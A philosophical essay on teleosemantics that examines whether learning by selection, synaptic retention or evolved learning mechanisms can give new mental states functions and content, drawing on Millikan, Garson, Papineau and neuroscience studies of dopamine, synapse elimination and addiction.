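In *Learning and Selection Processes*, Artiga (2010) argues that operant conditioning is selection and gives animals new functions. He accepts that much learning, including language learning, is not selection. In conditioning, he counts the animal's repetition of an action as the copying that selection requires. The action becomes more likely each time a reward follows it and less likely when an expected reward fails to appear.

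He doesn't argue for this at length, and it doesn't resolve the worry about common causes. Garson and Papineau agree that learning can be selection, but they reject the idea that synapses, the junctions between neurons, reproduce when an animal learns. A successful synapse may help its neuron form more synapses, but they compare this to a parent whose first child brings her so much joy that she has another. The first child is a cause of the second, but the second is not a copy of the first. They also see no reason why the later synapses should resemble the successful one more than the failed ones. Behaviours do better on this point, because the rewards for a pigeon's earlier pecks make its latest peck much more like them than like its scratching.

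Artiga's main concern is an objection from the philosopher Carolyn Price, that animals can learn the wrong thing. In his example, one mouse gets sick from eating aconite, which is poisonous, and learns to avoid it. Another gets sick from blackberries, but only because acid rain fell on them that morning, and learns to avoid them, though they are the most nutritious fruit in its diet. The second mouse has learned the wrong thing, yet both mice learned in the same way. If the learning process alone determined what a mouse is supposed to do, the second mouse would be right to avoid blackberries. Price infers that the standard comes from evolution, which gave the learning mechanism its function.

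Artiga agrees in the case of food aversions. Mice have evolved to avoid anything that smells like something that made them sick, because this tendency usually kept their ancestors away from poison. The second mouse follows the same tendency, but its avoidance does not keep it from poison, and evolution is enough to explain this mistake. Dretske's blue jay is a similar case. It also learns from a single bad meal, so it is hard to find repeated cycles in its learning. If the definition from Hull and colleagues is right, Dretske's recruitment does not have to be selection.

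Artiga thinks that Dretske's example of a rat in a box is different, because rats cannot have evolved a rule about levers and lights. The most specific rule that evolution could have given the rat is to do whatever gets reinforced. Only the rat's own history of rewards determines that it is supposed to press the lever in this box. Artiga concludes that rats evolved a mechanism that runs a second selection process, which creates new functions. The rat can still learn the wrong thing, because the mechanism evolved to increase the rat's fitness, and what the rat learns may fail to do that.

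This shows that the two sources of functions are compatible, but the rat may not need both. If the rat is supposed to do whatever gets reinforced, and pressing the lever got reinforced, then the rat is supposed to press the lever. Pressing would therefore get its function from the evolved mechanism alone, whether or not the presses count as copies of one another. Artiga also limits his claim to new skills. He leaves aside new knowledge and does not discuss what the rat represents, so his argument does not yet show that learning selects beliefs.

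### Learning without trials

People learn most of what they know about distant places by reading or hearing it. Kingsbury's example is her own belief that Paris is the capital of France. She read a sentence, forgot the typeface and the colour of the ink, and remembered the meaning. She discarded those details, but not a rival belief such as that London is the capital of France. Testimony may sometimes help a person choose between ideas they already had, but often they had no ideas on the subject. The philosopher Scott Soames argues that someone can acquire such a belief just by hearing, understanding and accepting the sentence, without knowing where Paris or France is.

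The belief also didn't have to be useful. Conditioned animals learn only what is rewarded fairly soon, whereas people learn facts that may never be useful to them. Kingsbury allows that people may be built to enjoy acquiring beliefs, especially ones they take to be well confirmed. But even if every new fact came with a small reward, there would still be no alternatives to select from. She concludes that learning from testimony is definitely not selection, and this is enough to refute the claim that learned beliefs in general get their functions from selection.

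A defender of Papineau might reply that selection acts earlier, on the habits of trust that produce our beliefs. People learn by trial and error which sources to trust, and a habit of trusting atlases may have won out over a habit of trusting a boastful uncle. That would give the habit a function, but it wouldn't explain why one belief from the atlas is about Paris and another about Madrid.

Animals can learn without trials too. Artiga reports Price's example of a lion cub that learns what to hunt, and how, by watching older lions. The cub can do this long before it can hunt, so it isn't learning from its own successes and failures.

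### Whether selected concepts would be enough

The belief about Paris differs from the one about Madrid in the concepts it contains. Perhaps, then, selection works on concepts, and people can combine those concepts into beliefs they have never tested. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini describes his theory of concept learning as selectional. He holds that infants have many highly specific structures before any experience, and that experience determines which of them develop.

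Kingsbury doubts that this is selection in the required sense. In Piattelli-Palmarini's account, some of the early structures last and others disappear, but none multiplies. One could instead treat each use of a concept as a descendant of earlier uses, but then the difficulty about the gardener's plantings arises again.

It is also unclear what would favour one concept over another. A concept does nothing for its owner until it forms part of a belief or desire that affects behaviour, and infants sort things into kinds before they can do much about them. Kingsbury suggests that infants may benefit from the subtle social behaviour they do show, or that they may enjoy dividing up their surroundings more finely. She calls the second idea pure speculation.

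She argues that even if concepts have selected functions, it does not follow that beliefs do. The meaning of a belief depends on the meanings of its concepts, but the function of a whole does not depend in the same way on the functions of its parts. A can-opener has a handle for turning a cog, a cog for turning a blade, and a blade for cutting through the lid. Suppose these parts came from other devices and fell together by accident into something that opens cans. Each part would still have a function, but the whole would not have the function of opening cans, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it for that.

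This example seems right about the can-opener, but beliefs don't come together by accident. People can combine concepts, and evolution may have given that ability a function. If so, beliefs might get their functions from the ability that produces them. But that would be Millikan's explanation, on which functions derive from an evolved mechanism, not Papineau's.

Kingsbury also leaves teleosemanticists the option of dropping the requirement that beliefs have functions. If selection gives concepts functions of the right kind, concepts have content, and beliefs can get their content from their concepts. The belief about Paris would then be about Paris without having a function itself. This is a substantial departure from the claim that a belief's function determines its content, but it keeps what matters most to teleosemantics, a standard of correctness that comes from a history of selection.

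It leaves a lot for the account of concepts to explain. Devitt noted that any theory that traces content to causal interactions with the world must derive what each concept refers to from interactions that involve whole thoughts. When the gardener gets good tomatoes, her success is due to a single belief about acidity, nutrients and a variety of tomato. Papineau suggested that the purpose of a concept is to let people form certain beliefs, and inferred that its purpose is to refer to something. Devitt allowed that this inference might work but found it very quick.

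### Concepts that lead to contradictions

Millikan later proposed a test that applies more directly to concepts. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), which Garson and Papineau draw on, she says that a person's concept of a thing comes with a mechanism for recognising that thing when it turns up again. The concept refers to whatever the mechanism has the function of recognising. Some of these mechanisms may be innate. People develop mechanisms for recognising new things, such as traffic lights, by trial and error, and keep them unless they lead to contradictions.

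Suppose someone has a mechanism that responds to both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation, so they take the two to be the same stuff. They eat cotton candy and judge that the stuff is sweet. Later they eat fibreglass and judge that it is not. Because these judgements contradict, the person either gives up the mechanism or looks more closely and then refines it or splits it in two. A mechanism that responds to a single thing will produce far fewer contradictions, so it will tend to last.

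Shea describes the hypothesis as one about "consistency testers". On this hypothesis, when people apply a concept in two ways and get conflicting judgements, they become less inclined to apply it in those ways again. Shea thinks that if human minds work like this, a selection mechanism is central to conceptual thinking.

The proposal removes some of the trouble with infants, since a contradiction can count against a concept without any outside reward or punishment. It also helps with Fodor's child, who called an aeroplane a bird. A child who keeps doing this will sooner or later judge both that birds have feathers and that this "bird" has none. That contradiction gives us a reason to say that the child's way of recognising birds went wrong, even though no teacher intervened. But the proposal helps only if the child meets both kinds of thing and notices a difference. Someone who never tastes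 fibreglass, or learns anything else about it that is untrue of cotton candy, could keep recognising the two as the same stuff without contradicting themselves.

The test also relies on other concepts. The concept of sweetness exposed the confusion, so it must already have been fairly reliable. A brain could perhaps detect a contradiction from its form alone, if it stored the same sentence once with a "not" and once without. But it would still need a reason to blame the concept of the stuff instead of the concept of sweetness or one of the two tastings. The test therefore seems better suited to improving existing concepts than to explaining how the first ones got their content.

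Millikan's account also doesn't supply the copying that Kingsbury asked for. The closest thing it has to reproduction is when one way of recognising things splits into two, and this happens to the ones that fail. The ones that succeed stay as they are, like the gardener's last hypothesis. They count as selected only if outlasting the alternatives is enough, as Garson and Papineau maintain.

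## Selection among synapses without copying

Kingsbury's main reason for doubting that learning is selection was that it is hard to find anything in a learning brain that copies itself. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, replies that functions do not depend on copying. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more, or last longer, than other members of a population. The reproduction condition covers whatever the older selected-effects theory covers, such as hearts. The condition of lasting longer, which he calls differential retention, adds things that persist without having offspring. The most important example for learning is the synapse.

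Garson argues that a history of retention, like a history of reproduction, separates functions from side effects, helps explain why a trait exists, and allows for malfunction. Suppose a brain has kept a synapse because it carried signals from one eye. Carrying those signals, unlike the synapse's other effects, explains why it is still there, and if it later stops carrying them, it malfunctions. In Garson's view, anyone who thinks these features are enough to give zebra stripes a function should say the same about the synapse. He allows that someone might hold the older theory for a different reason, such as believing that evolutionary biologists simply mean "evolved by natural selection" when they speak of functions, and his argument would not persuade that person.

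### Connections that drive each other out

Garson takes a clear example from Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel's experiments of the early 1960s. Most neurons in a normal kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If a patch covers one eye from birth, then within a few months most of these neurons respond only to the other eye, and removing the patch does not change this. In kittens with both eyes covered, the neurons go on responding to both, so disuse alone does not explain the loss. The experimenters inferred that the open eye's connections drive out the covered eye's. Something similar happens in muscle. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one still does.

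On Garson's theory, the synapses that survive in the kitten acquire the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain. This description of their effect is rather generous, because they survived by being more active than their rivals, and a synapse that was just as active for some other reason would presumably have survived too. Garson notes that the change helps the kitten by sharpening the open eye's vision, but the synapses did not survive because of this benefit. If competition among synapses is to give inner states a standard of correctness, its outcome should depend on how the animal's behaviour turns out.

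### A rat with two synapses

Garson and Papineau describe a simple model in which it does. They imagine a rat in a new environment with red things, which it can eat, and blue things, which it can't. One neuron in the rat tends to respond to red things and another to blue things. Each has a synapse onto a third neuron, whose activity makes the rat feed. The rat comes across a red thing, the first neuron fires, and the rat bites and gets food. Then it comes across a blue thing, the second neuron fires, and the rat bites and gets nothing. As a result, its brain keeps the first neuron's synapse and eliminates the second's.

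Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving synapse has the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding led to its retention. But the lost synapse caused feeding too. The difference is that food was present when the surviving synapse did so, and its function therefore has to include the circumstances. Garson and Papineau can include them, since some traits have the function of producing an effect in response to a condition. The pineal gland, for instance, has the function of releasing melatonin when the light dims.

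What the synapse's activity represents then depends on the version of teleosemantics. Millikan and Papineau look at what uses the signal. Feeding succeeds only if there is something edible, so the content is that something edible is there. Neander looks at what produces the signal, so on her view the content is that something red is there. If someone drops a red bead into the cage and the rat bites it, the rat has misrepresented the bead on Millikan and Papineau's view but not on Neander's. On either view the content can be new, because the rat's ancestors need not have encountered such things.

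Garson and Papineau prefer the first view, partly because of a problem about distance. Light from the red thing forms a pattern on the rat's retina, and the neuron responds to that pattern as reliably as to the thing itself. A theory based only on what the neuron responds to therefore has to explain why the signal is not about the pattern. A theory based on feeding avoids this problem because only the red thing can feed the rat.

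The model is also meant to cover larger structures. A chain of synapses could replace the single synapse, as could a whole group, if the group that responds most vigorously to dogs becomes stronger than one that responds less. If two neurons respond to the same thing and the brain keeps the one that fires faster, the state with content would be a burst of firing at a certain rate. Dretske never said what mechanism was behind recruitment, and Garson suggests that selection among synapses is how it could happen in a real brain.

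### What the dopamine and zebrafish studies measured

Garson and Papineau's first evidence that brains learn in something like this way comes from dopamine. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains through electrodes. Witten and colleagues narrowed this down in 2011 by using light to switch on chosen neurons. They found that rats would stimulate their own dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz and others had meanwhile recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired strongly at an unexpected reward and much less at an expected one. On the widely accepted interpretation, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

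Garson and Papineau acknowledge that it is less clear how this signal changes behaviour. One plausible idea is that a burst of dopamine reaches many synapses but strengthens only those that were active at that moment. The synapses connect the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and may carry information about what the animal is perceiving. Schultz and Anthony Dickinson wrote in 2000 that the result would be the "biasing, prioritization, or selection of certain inputs over others". In an earlier paper, Schultz and his colleagues proposed that dopamine influences an animal's choices by changing the level of competition in the dorsal striatum.

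The dopamine work supports part of the model. It makes it likely that rewards change synapses because of what those synapses led to, but it does not establish that unrewarded synapses disappear. The recordings measured when dopamine neurons fire, and the stimulation experiments measured what rats will do to make them fire. Neither followed individual synapses to see which ones lasted. An input could also lose the competition to control the animal's next movement every day and still survive.

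The zebrafish evidence is about survival and growth. Axons from the fish's retina compete for places in the optic tectum, a part of the brain that handles vision. Garson and Papineau cite work suggesting that an axon that wins a place can send out new branches and connect to further neurons, and might then enter further rounds of competition. In one of two studies they cite, Hua and colleagues (2005) silenced some of the axons in living fish, and these axons grew less and formed fewer branches. The difference went away when the surrounding axons were silenced too, which is good evidence of competition. In the other study, *Retinotopic order in the absence of axon competition*, Gosse and colleagues (2008) produced fish with a single retinal axon. It still reached the right part of the tectum, though its branches took up more room than usual. So in these fish competition seems to limit how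 far an axon spreads more than it determines where the axon goes. Neither study made the outcome depend on a reward.

Neuroscientists disagree about how common selection among synapses is. Garson names Dale Purves and his colleagues, and Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, as critics who think other ways of forming synapses matter more. He replies that they criticize a crude version of the idea, in which the brain starts with a large surplus of synapses at birth and then eliminates many of them, whereas its defenders describe repeated rounds of growth and elimination. He also cites a 2016 genetic study of schizophrenia as a sign that the process matters for normal cognition. But eliminating synapses could be important without being selection in his sense, which requires that what a synapse does affects whether it stays.

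### Whether rocks have functions too

If lasting longer is enough to give a thing a function, many things seem to have one. On Kingsbury's beach, the hard rocks outlast the soft ones because they are hard. Yet their hardness is not for anything, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Small stars likewise outlast large ones, but their small size is not for anything either.

Requiring copying would not exclude all such cases. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to clone smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Few people would say that the crystals or the bearings have functions, so the older theory also needs a way to exclude things that get sorted by accident.

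The first of Garson and Papineau's two suggestions is that the rocks have no history of cumulative selection. An eye results from many rounds of selection, each building on the one before, whereas the waves sort the rocks once. But Garson and Papineau hesitate to make this a requirement, because it would exclude cases they want to keep. Dark wings spread among the peppered moths of nineteenth-century Manchester as pollution increased, apparently in a single step, and many biologists would still say that the dark wings are for camouflage. The rat's muscles are similar, because the neuron that keeps its place on a muscle fibre does not usually go on to make new connections.

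Their other reply is that selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. One synapse may last because another does not, but how fast one rock wears away does not affect how long other rocks last.

Neander then asked about rocks in a pile. When the waves come in, these rocks rub against each other, so the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. In reply, Garson borrowed a measure from the philosopher John Matthewson, who holds that each member of a real population affects many of the others and not only its neighbours:

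linkage = (pairs of members that affect each other's chances) / (all possible pairs).

In a pyramid of ten rocks with four in the bottom row, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. Among neurons that compete for a single muscle fibre, it is nearly 1. But Roloff (2023) points out in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* that this reply fails for a small enough pile. In a pile of three rocks, each can touch both of the others, and then the linkage is 1. Brandon Conley suggested shaking the rocks in a container, and Peter Schulte suggested having them smash into each other as they roll down a mountain.

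In 2024 Garson conceded that his criterion had wrongly counted rocks in a shaker as a population. Schulte had proposed that members of a population must compete, and Garson added that they must compete over something. On his revised definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type that use a common resource and affect one another's chances because each one's use affects the others' ability to use it. Animals at a waterhole qualify, whether they push each other away or help each other to the water. The definition excludes the rocks because a rock that grinds down another is not using up anything the other needs.

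Requiring competition excludes the rocks, but the synapses may not meet the requirement easily. The neurons in the muscle compete for a place that only one can have. It is less clear what the rat's two synapses compete for. In the model, the brain keeps one because a red thing turned out to be food, and eliminates the other because a blue thing did not. If the rat had never met a red thing, the blue one would still have disappointed it, and its brain might have eliminated the second synapse anyway. Each synapse's survival would then be as independent of the other's as it is for two rocks on the beach. Garson and Papineau could add that the synapses compete for space or nourishment on the neuron they share. But whether the surviving synapse had a function would then depend on a detail of cell biology that seems to have little to do with whether the rat has learned that red things are food.

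An example from Garson's 2019 book, which Roloff quotes, has a different problem. An octopus has a neuron that responds to crabs, with one synapse that leads to attack and another that leads to retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain inhibits the attack synapse, so the octopus will probably retreat next time. Garson says that the retreat synapse now has the function of causing retreat, because causing retreat is why it outlasted the attack synapse. But the octopus has not yet retreated from anything. The retreat synapse is still at full strength because attacking led to pain. By Garson's definition, it should acquire the function only once actual retreats have helped to keep it in place.

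### Whether such functions are marginal

Garson requires members of a population to be of the same type because different species also compete for resources. Birds and crabs may hunt the same prey in an estuary, but biologists do not count them as one population. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this requirement fails because it is either arbitrary, which is Garson's own complaint about requiring copying, or, in a principled version, still lets competition between species create functions. The paper proposes to count only "selection for service". If this means selection for doing something for a larger system, it would suit teleosemantics well, since it would include synapses, which do something for the animal they belong to, and exclude rocks on a beach.

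Roloff doubts that anyone has yet found a workable boundary for a population of synapses. A synapse cannot outlive its animal, so in a way it also competes with the animal's rivals and with the neurons in their heads. He thinks that even with a clear boundary, retention would explain less than reproduction does. Reproduction can explain how a trait spread, whereas retention can explain only why a particular thing still exists, and a population without offspring can only shrink. Roloff concludes that functions acquired through retention are at best a marginal case, and he would rather trace a synapse's function to the evolved mechanism that strengthened it. His contrast between spreading and lasting is sound, but it may not matter much for content. A theory of content needs a past effect that explains why a state still does what it does, and a single synapse can have such an effect without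 leaving descendants.

The opposite response is to let the rocks have functions. *Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat 2021) argues that the requirement of interaction is as arbitrary as the requirement of copying. Standard models of natural selection often leave interaction out. For example, two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates undergo selection even when there is more than enough food for both. Bourrat thinks that a rock's hardness does have the function of resisting erosion, but that this function is uninteresting because useful changes cannot spread and build up among things that do not multiply. He suggests that functions come in degrees, and that a rock's would be much weaker than a heart's. If so, some states might represent things only to a low degree.

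Garson answers that a definition of function should respect how biologists use the word, and they do not say that rocks malfunction. He also wants functions to be independent of anyone's interests. Whether animals affect each other's access to water does not depend on anyone's interests, but "the wolves of Idaho" are a group only because someone chose that boundary.

Bourrat's view is less of a problem for explaining meaning than it first seems, because a rock with a function would still not represent anything. Nothing uses the rock's hardness to guide what it does. But his view does weaken the case for treating retention as a source of error. If a crumbling rock falls short of the same sort of standard as a rat that bites a red bead, what makes the rat's failure a mistake about the world? One difference is that the results of the rat's earlier bites changed the connections that produced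 those bites, while no such feedback helps to explain why a rock is hard.

### Whether one synapse can be about food

Even if a synapse has a function, its activity may not be about anything as distant as food. The philosopher Rosa Cao raised this doubt in *A teleosemantic approach to information in the brain* (2012). Small groups of cells have little access to anything beyond the activity of nearby cells. When a burst of neurotransmitter crosses a synapse, the most it could mean to the receiving cell is that the gap contains a certain amount of neurotransmitter.

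Garson and Papineau reply that Cao gives no reason why a signal must be about its nearest cause. On the view that a signal's content depends on its user, the content is whatever must be present for the user to do its job in the way it did in the past. If the user is the rat's feeding machinery, the content is something edible, however many cells lie between the food and the signal.

This answers the worry about distance, but only if the feeding machinery is the right user to consider. The next neuron also receives the signal, but Cao doesn't treat it as a user of information about food, because it is in whole organisms that we "see both flexibility and competence to act" (quoted in *Evolving Enactivism*). A rat can look for food, try different things and do better or worse as a result, whereas the receiving neuron just fires when it gets enough input. Garson and Papineau can accept much of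 this, because the synapse in their model is part of a rat, but they would then have to give up the idea that competition between two synapses is enough for content. If the same two synapses competed in a dish, one could outlast the other without either ever having been about food.

### Learning that changes connections by degrees

Much ordinary learning makes connections stronger or weaker without removing any. In Garson and Papineau's model, the rat's brain eliminates a synapse, but in Garson's octopus example, pain only inhibits one. Dopamine also appears to strengthen some inputs relative to others. Taken literally, Garson's definition does not cover these milder changes, since a synapse at half strength has lasted as long as one at full strength.

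It would be a small step to say that a synapse's function is whatever effect explains why it is stronger than others. The red synapse would be strong because biting red things led to food, which follows the same pattern of explanation as before. Garson also suggests that what trial-and-error learning retains may be a disposition to behave in a certain way. This seems to fit gradual learning better. A synapse may weaken until it can no longer make the rat bite blue things, and the disposition is then gone even though the synapse remains. If blue things later became edible, the rat could presumably recover the disposition by strengthening the old synapse.

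But neither version guarantees competition, because a reward can strengthen one connection and leave the others unchanged. Under Hebb's rule, connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. Garson denies that this rule creates new functions by itself, because one synapse can strengthen without another weakening. He says that it can at most amplify existing functions. By the same reasoning, a reward that strengthened only the red synapse would not give it a new function either. Yet the rat would have learned the same thing about red things whether or not its other connections weakened.

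Gradual change also makes it harder to say which effect a synapse is there for. In the model, each synapse takes part in one behaviour, and a single trial decides its fate. A synapse in a real brain may contribute to many behaviours, and its present strength may result from thousands of small increases and decreases with different causes. Garson and Papineau's suggestion that functions can belong to groups of synapses helps, but the same synapse may belong to many groups.

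Retention and elimination therefore describe the wiring of a young animal's eyes and muscles better than they describe most learning from reward. There is good evidence that connections in the young animal compete and eliminate one another, but the outcome does not depend on whether the animal's behaviour succeeds. Rewards do make the outcome depend on success, but they seem to work largely by adjusting the strengths of synapses, and the case that synapses compete is weaker there. If synapses adjusted by reward have functions, it is probably because their past effects help to explain their present strength, whether or not they outcompeted other synapses. Even this explanation is not available for classical conditioning, where Garson and Papineau accept that a connection forms regardless of its effects, so its function has to come from somewhere else.

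## Functions passed down from an evolved learning mechanism

Garson and Papineau trace the function of a classically conditioned connection to the mechanism that formed it. They take the idea from Millikan's account of derived functions, which a mechanism passes on to the things it makes. Her usual example is the chameleon.

Suppose chameleons have a mechanism that rearranges the pigment in their skin to match whatever they are sitting on, and that it spread because it hid them from predators. (Real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, as Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, but the example doesn't depend on this.) One day a chameleon climbs onto a yellow garden chair, and its skin turns a shade that no earlier chameleon's skin has had. Natural selection therefore can't have favoured this shade. But the mechanism's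 function is to make the skin match the surface underneath, so for the moment its function is to turn the skin this yellow. The mechanism hides the animal by matching the surface, so the yellow skin has the derived function of hiding the chameleon on this chair by matching it.

Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, uses an adding machine to explain why such a function is less new than it looks. When someone enters 59 and 79, the machine gives 138, perhaps for the first time, but it is still adding the numbers entered, as it always does. Likewise, the chameleon's mechanism always produces the same relation between skin and surface, though the colours differ. Millikan makes an exception for a machine that looks up every answer in a stored table, because then no general principle explains why each sum comes out right.

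On Millikan's short definition, an item has a derived function if it comes from a device that has this function and normally performs it by making items of that sort. Roloff spells the idea out in three conditions. A mechanism's product has the derived function of bringing about an effect if and only if:

1. The mechanism has the function of making such a product and the function of bringing about the effect.
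2. The mechanism brings about the effect by making the product.
3. The mechanism made this product in roughly the way such mechanisms did when they succeeded in the past.

The second condition limits what a product can inherit. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other. If a mechanism has two independent jobs, its product inherits only the job that the mechanism does by making that product. The third condition excludes lucky accidents. A chameleon that fell into yellow paint might be just as well hidden on the chair, but the paint would not have the function of hiding it.

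### From skin colour to learning

Millikan treats learning in the same way. A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, through a mechanism whose function is to get it to eat whatever she eats. If she eats sea urchins, the baby ends up in a state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. The baby doesn't have to try various foods and be rewarded for the right one. Derived functions can therefore cover learning by example, which was an obstacle for Papineau's view that learning is selection.

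The dog that learns to expect food when it hears a bell is a similar case. Garson and Papineau assume that some earlier selection already lets the dog represent bells and food. The bell rings several times shortly before food arrives. Each time, the neurons that respond to the bell and those that respond to food are active together, so the connection between them grows stronger, as Hebb's rule predicts. The connection would have grown just as strong if it had made the dog bark at the wall, so nothing in the dog's life selected it for its effects.

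But the mechanism that forms such connections does have a history of selection. It presumably helped ancestral animals prepare for food or danger by forming connections that fitted the regularities around them. Garson and Papineau suppose that its function is to form connections that represent whatever regularities an animal meets. Food follows the bell where this dog lives, so the new connection has the derived function of preparing the dog for food when the bell rings, and it represents that food will follow. The connection can have this function even if none of the dog's ancestors heard a bell before being fed. If the owner rings the bell but has no food to give, the connection misrepresents what is coming.

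On this account, the dog's experience explains why the connection is about bells rather than whistles, but what the learning mechanism was selected to do sets the standard that the connection can fail to meet. So learning gives the connection a meaning only because the mechanism has a function that came from evolution.

### How far derived functions reach

Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that Millikan's theory, when read in detail, can deal with novel mental states. Garson was less convinced in his 2019 book. He pointed out that a bee can indicate a new location by varying the angle or speed of its dance, but can't represent communism or flatbed scanners that way. Roloff replies that this is a limitation of the bee's dance, not of derived functions. People may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone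 first hears about democracy, the mechanism's function at that moment is to form a concept of democracy. The concept's derived function is then to collect and store information about democracies.

The definition of derived functions allows this. But the chameleon is an easy case, because "the same colour as the surface" picks out one colour, while "whatever the person has just encountered" is much less definite. Someone who meets a beagle has also met a dog, a mammal and a thing with floppy ears. Millikan has to specify more exactly which relation between experiences and concepts the mechanism was selected to produce in order to say which of these the new concept is about. Dretske had the same problem with the blue jay, whose butterfly had several properties at once. Millikan's proposal that people give up or refine concepts that lead to contradictions may help, since it describes one way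 a mechanism could settle on a single kind.

Another objection, from Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations*, is that Millikan needs two sorts of function, since direct functions rest on a history of selection and derived functions rest on the recent activity of some mechanism. Roloff answers that a derived function is a direct function under a more specific description. To say that the yellow skin is for hiding the chameleon on the chair is to say what the pigment mechanism was selected for and where the chameleon is sitting. Roloff's answer seems right, and it also applies to Garson and Papineau's theory. If synapses can get functions by outlasting competing synapses, some of those functions will be to produce a certain relation, and derived functions will follow from them.

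### Whether selection within a lifetime is redundant

If derived functions are enough to give the dog's inner states their meaning, they may also be enough for the rat in the two-synapse model, which learned that red things are edible. Operant conditioning, which is also an evolved mechanism, kept the synapse that led to food. Evolution presumably favoured this mechanism because it adapts behaviour to an animal's surroundings. The surviving synapse would then have the derived function of making the rat feed when something red is in front of it, whether or not the synapse had competed with anything, so the dispute about copying, rocks and populations would not affect what the rat's signal means.

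Garson and Papineau raise this objection themselves. They reply that their main claim, that teleosemantics can explain new contents, holds whether the functions come from evolution or from the rat's own past. They also think it is arbitrary to say that the selection of genes creates functions directly while the selection of synapses can only pass them on. But they add that this is perhaps "not an issue worth fighting over", because the two accounts give learned traits the same functions in all the familiar cases.

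If the two accounts agree about every familiar case, no such case can show that selection within a lifetime creates functions by itself. The only remaining support for that claim is the appeal to arbitrariness, which will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Roloff does, that retention explains less than reproduction does. Garson and Papineau therefore look for a case in which the accounts disagree.

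### What drug-seeking is for

Their example is addiction. Dopamine ordinarily strengthens the synapses that produced behaviour that brought a benefit, such as food. Cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and other addictive drugs cause high levels of dopamine without the benefit. This strengthens the synapses that led the animal to take the drug, making it more likely to take the drug again.

Garson and Papineau regard this as a separate, "rogue" selection mechanism. The evolved mechanism uses dopamine to favour behaviour that brings benefits, while the rogue one favours whatever releases dopamine. They find it natural to say that an addict's behaviour, and the synapses behind it, have the function of getting the addict alcohol or cocaine. They argue that this can't be a derived function, because the evolved mechanism is for producing behaviour that has brought biological benefits, and drug-taking has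 not. So the function would have to come from selection within the addict's own lifetime.

The argument assumes that animals learn what to repeat through dopamine. Some neuroscientists think dopamine mainly makes animals want things. If they are right, drugs may cause drug-seeking without selecting synapses in this way. But we can still test the philosophical point by assuming that Garson and Papineau have the biology right.

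Roloff replies that drug-seeking does have a derived function. Millikan requires only that a mechanism made its product in roughly the normal way. She needs this leeway because a deformed heart is still a heart, and a belief formed in misleading conditions is still a belief. In the addict's brain, dopamine strengthens synapses as it always does, and only the source of the dopamine is unusual. The synapses are therefore products of the evolved mechanism and inherit functions from it.

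Roloff also denies that the conditioning mechanism is malfunctioning. A broken coffee machine makes no coffee, and neither does one that has run out of coffee, but there is nothing wrong with the empty machine. The addict's conditioning mechanism is more like the empty machine, since it is in working order but the conditions are abnormal. (Heavy drug use may also damage the brain, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

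This shows that drug-seeking synapses may have derived functions, but it doesn't yet show which ones. Garson and Papineau say that the evolved mechanism is for repeating behaviour that brought benefits. One could also say that it is for repeating behaviour that released dopamine, and thereby for bringing benefits. Both descriptions fit the history, just as two descriptions fit the frog's eye, which helped the frog get food by detecting small, dark, moving things. If the second description is right, a drug-seeking synapse is for getting cocaine and thereby for benefiting the animal. It gets the cocaine, but this doesn't benefit the animal.

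A defender of derived functions can then agree that an addict's behaviour is for getting cocaine, so the fact that this sounds natural does not support the rogue mechanism. The accounts differ over whether the behaviour has fully succeeded once the addict has the cocaine. It has if its function comes only from the rogue mechanism, but not if its function is derived, because then it was also supposed to bring a benefit. This difference could affect what the animal represents. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cocaine, and when it sees the lever, a signal in its brain makes it press. By the standard of the rogue mechanism, the signal might mean that the drug is available, which is true. By evolution's standard, it might mean that something beneficial is available, which is false.

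Garson and Papineau could say that the synapse has functions from both sources, but this creates a problem for ordinary learning. They accept that the rogue mechanism also operates when an animal learns from food, unnoticed because it favours the same behaviour as the evolved one. In that case, the synapse that responds to red things survived because it led to dopamine as well as food, and dopamine is the more immediate reason. The synapse's activity might then mean "something that releases dopamine" instead of "something edible". Garson and Papineau need a reason to choose food, and the obvious one is that evolution shaped the reward system to get animals things like food.

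The addiction case therefore gives little support to the claim that selection within a lifetime creates functions independently of evolution. More plausibly, a sound mechanism produces drug-seeking in conditions it did not evolve for, and the drug-seeking fails at part of what it is for. Roloff doesn't think this refutes the functions that Garson and Papineau propose, since a synapse could have both such a function and a derived one. Because an addict's brain also evolved, the case cannot cleanly separate functions that come from selection within a lifetime from those that come from evolution.

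### Learning mechanisms that evolution did not select

The case is clearer when the learning mechanism itself has no history of selection. Roloff accepts that a mechanism without a function has no function to pass on. The first animal in which a chance mutation produced classical conditioning might have heard a rustle just before a snake bit it, and from then on frozen at every rustle. On Millikan's account, its new connection would have no function and so would not represent that a snake was coming, though the same connection in its distant descendants would. Her defenders can reply that the first heart had no function either. That reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept that the animal did not expect a snake than that the first heart had no function.

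If a chance duplicate of a person began to learn, its learned states would likewise have no derived functions. On Garson and Papineau's account, it could acquire functions by trial and error, provided that its synapses compete in the way the account requires. The associations it formed by classical conditioning would still have no functions, because there the account also relies on evolution. The duplicate could come to represent red berries as edible by eating them, but it could not come to represent that thunder follows lightning by seeing lightning and then hearing thunder. This distinction is odd, since the duplicate would learn both from its own experience.

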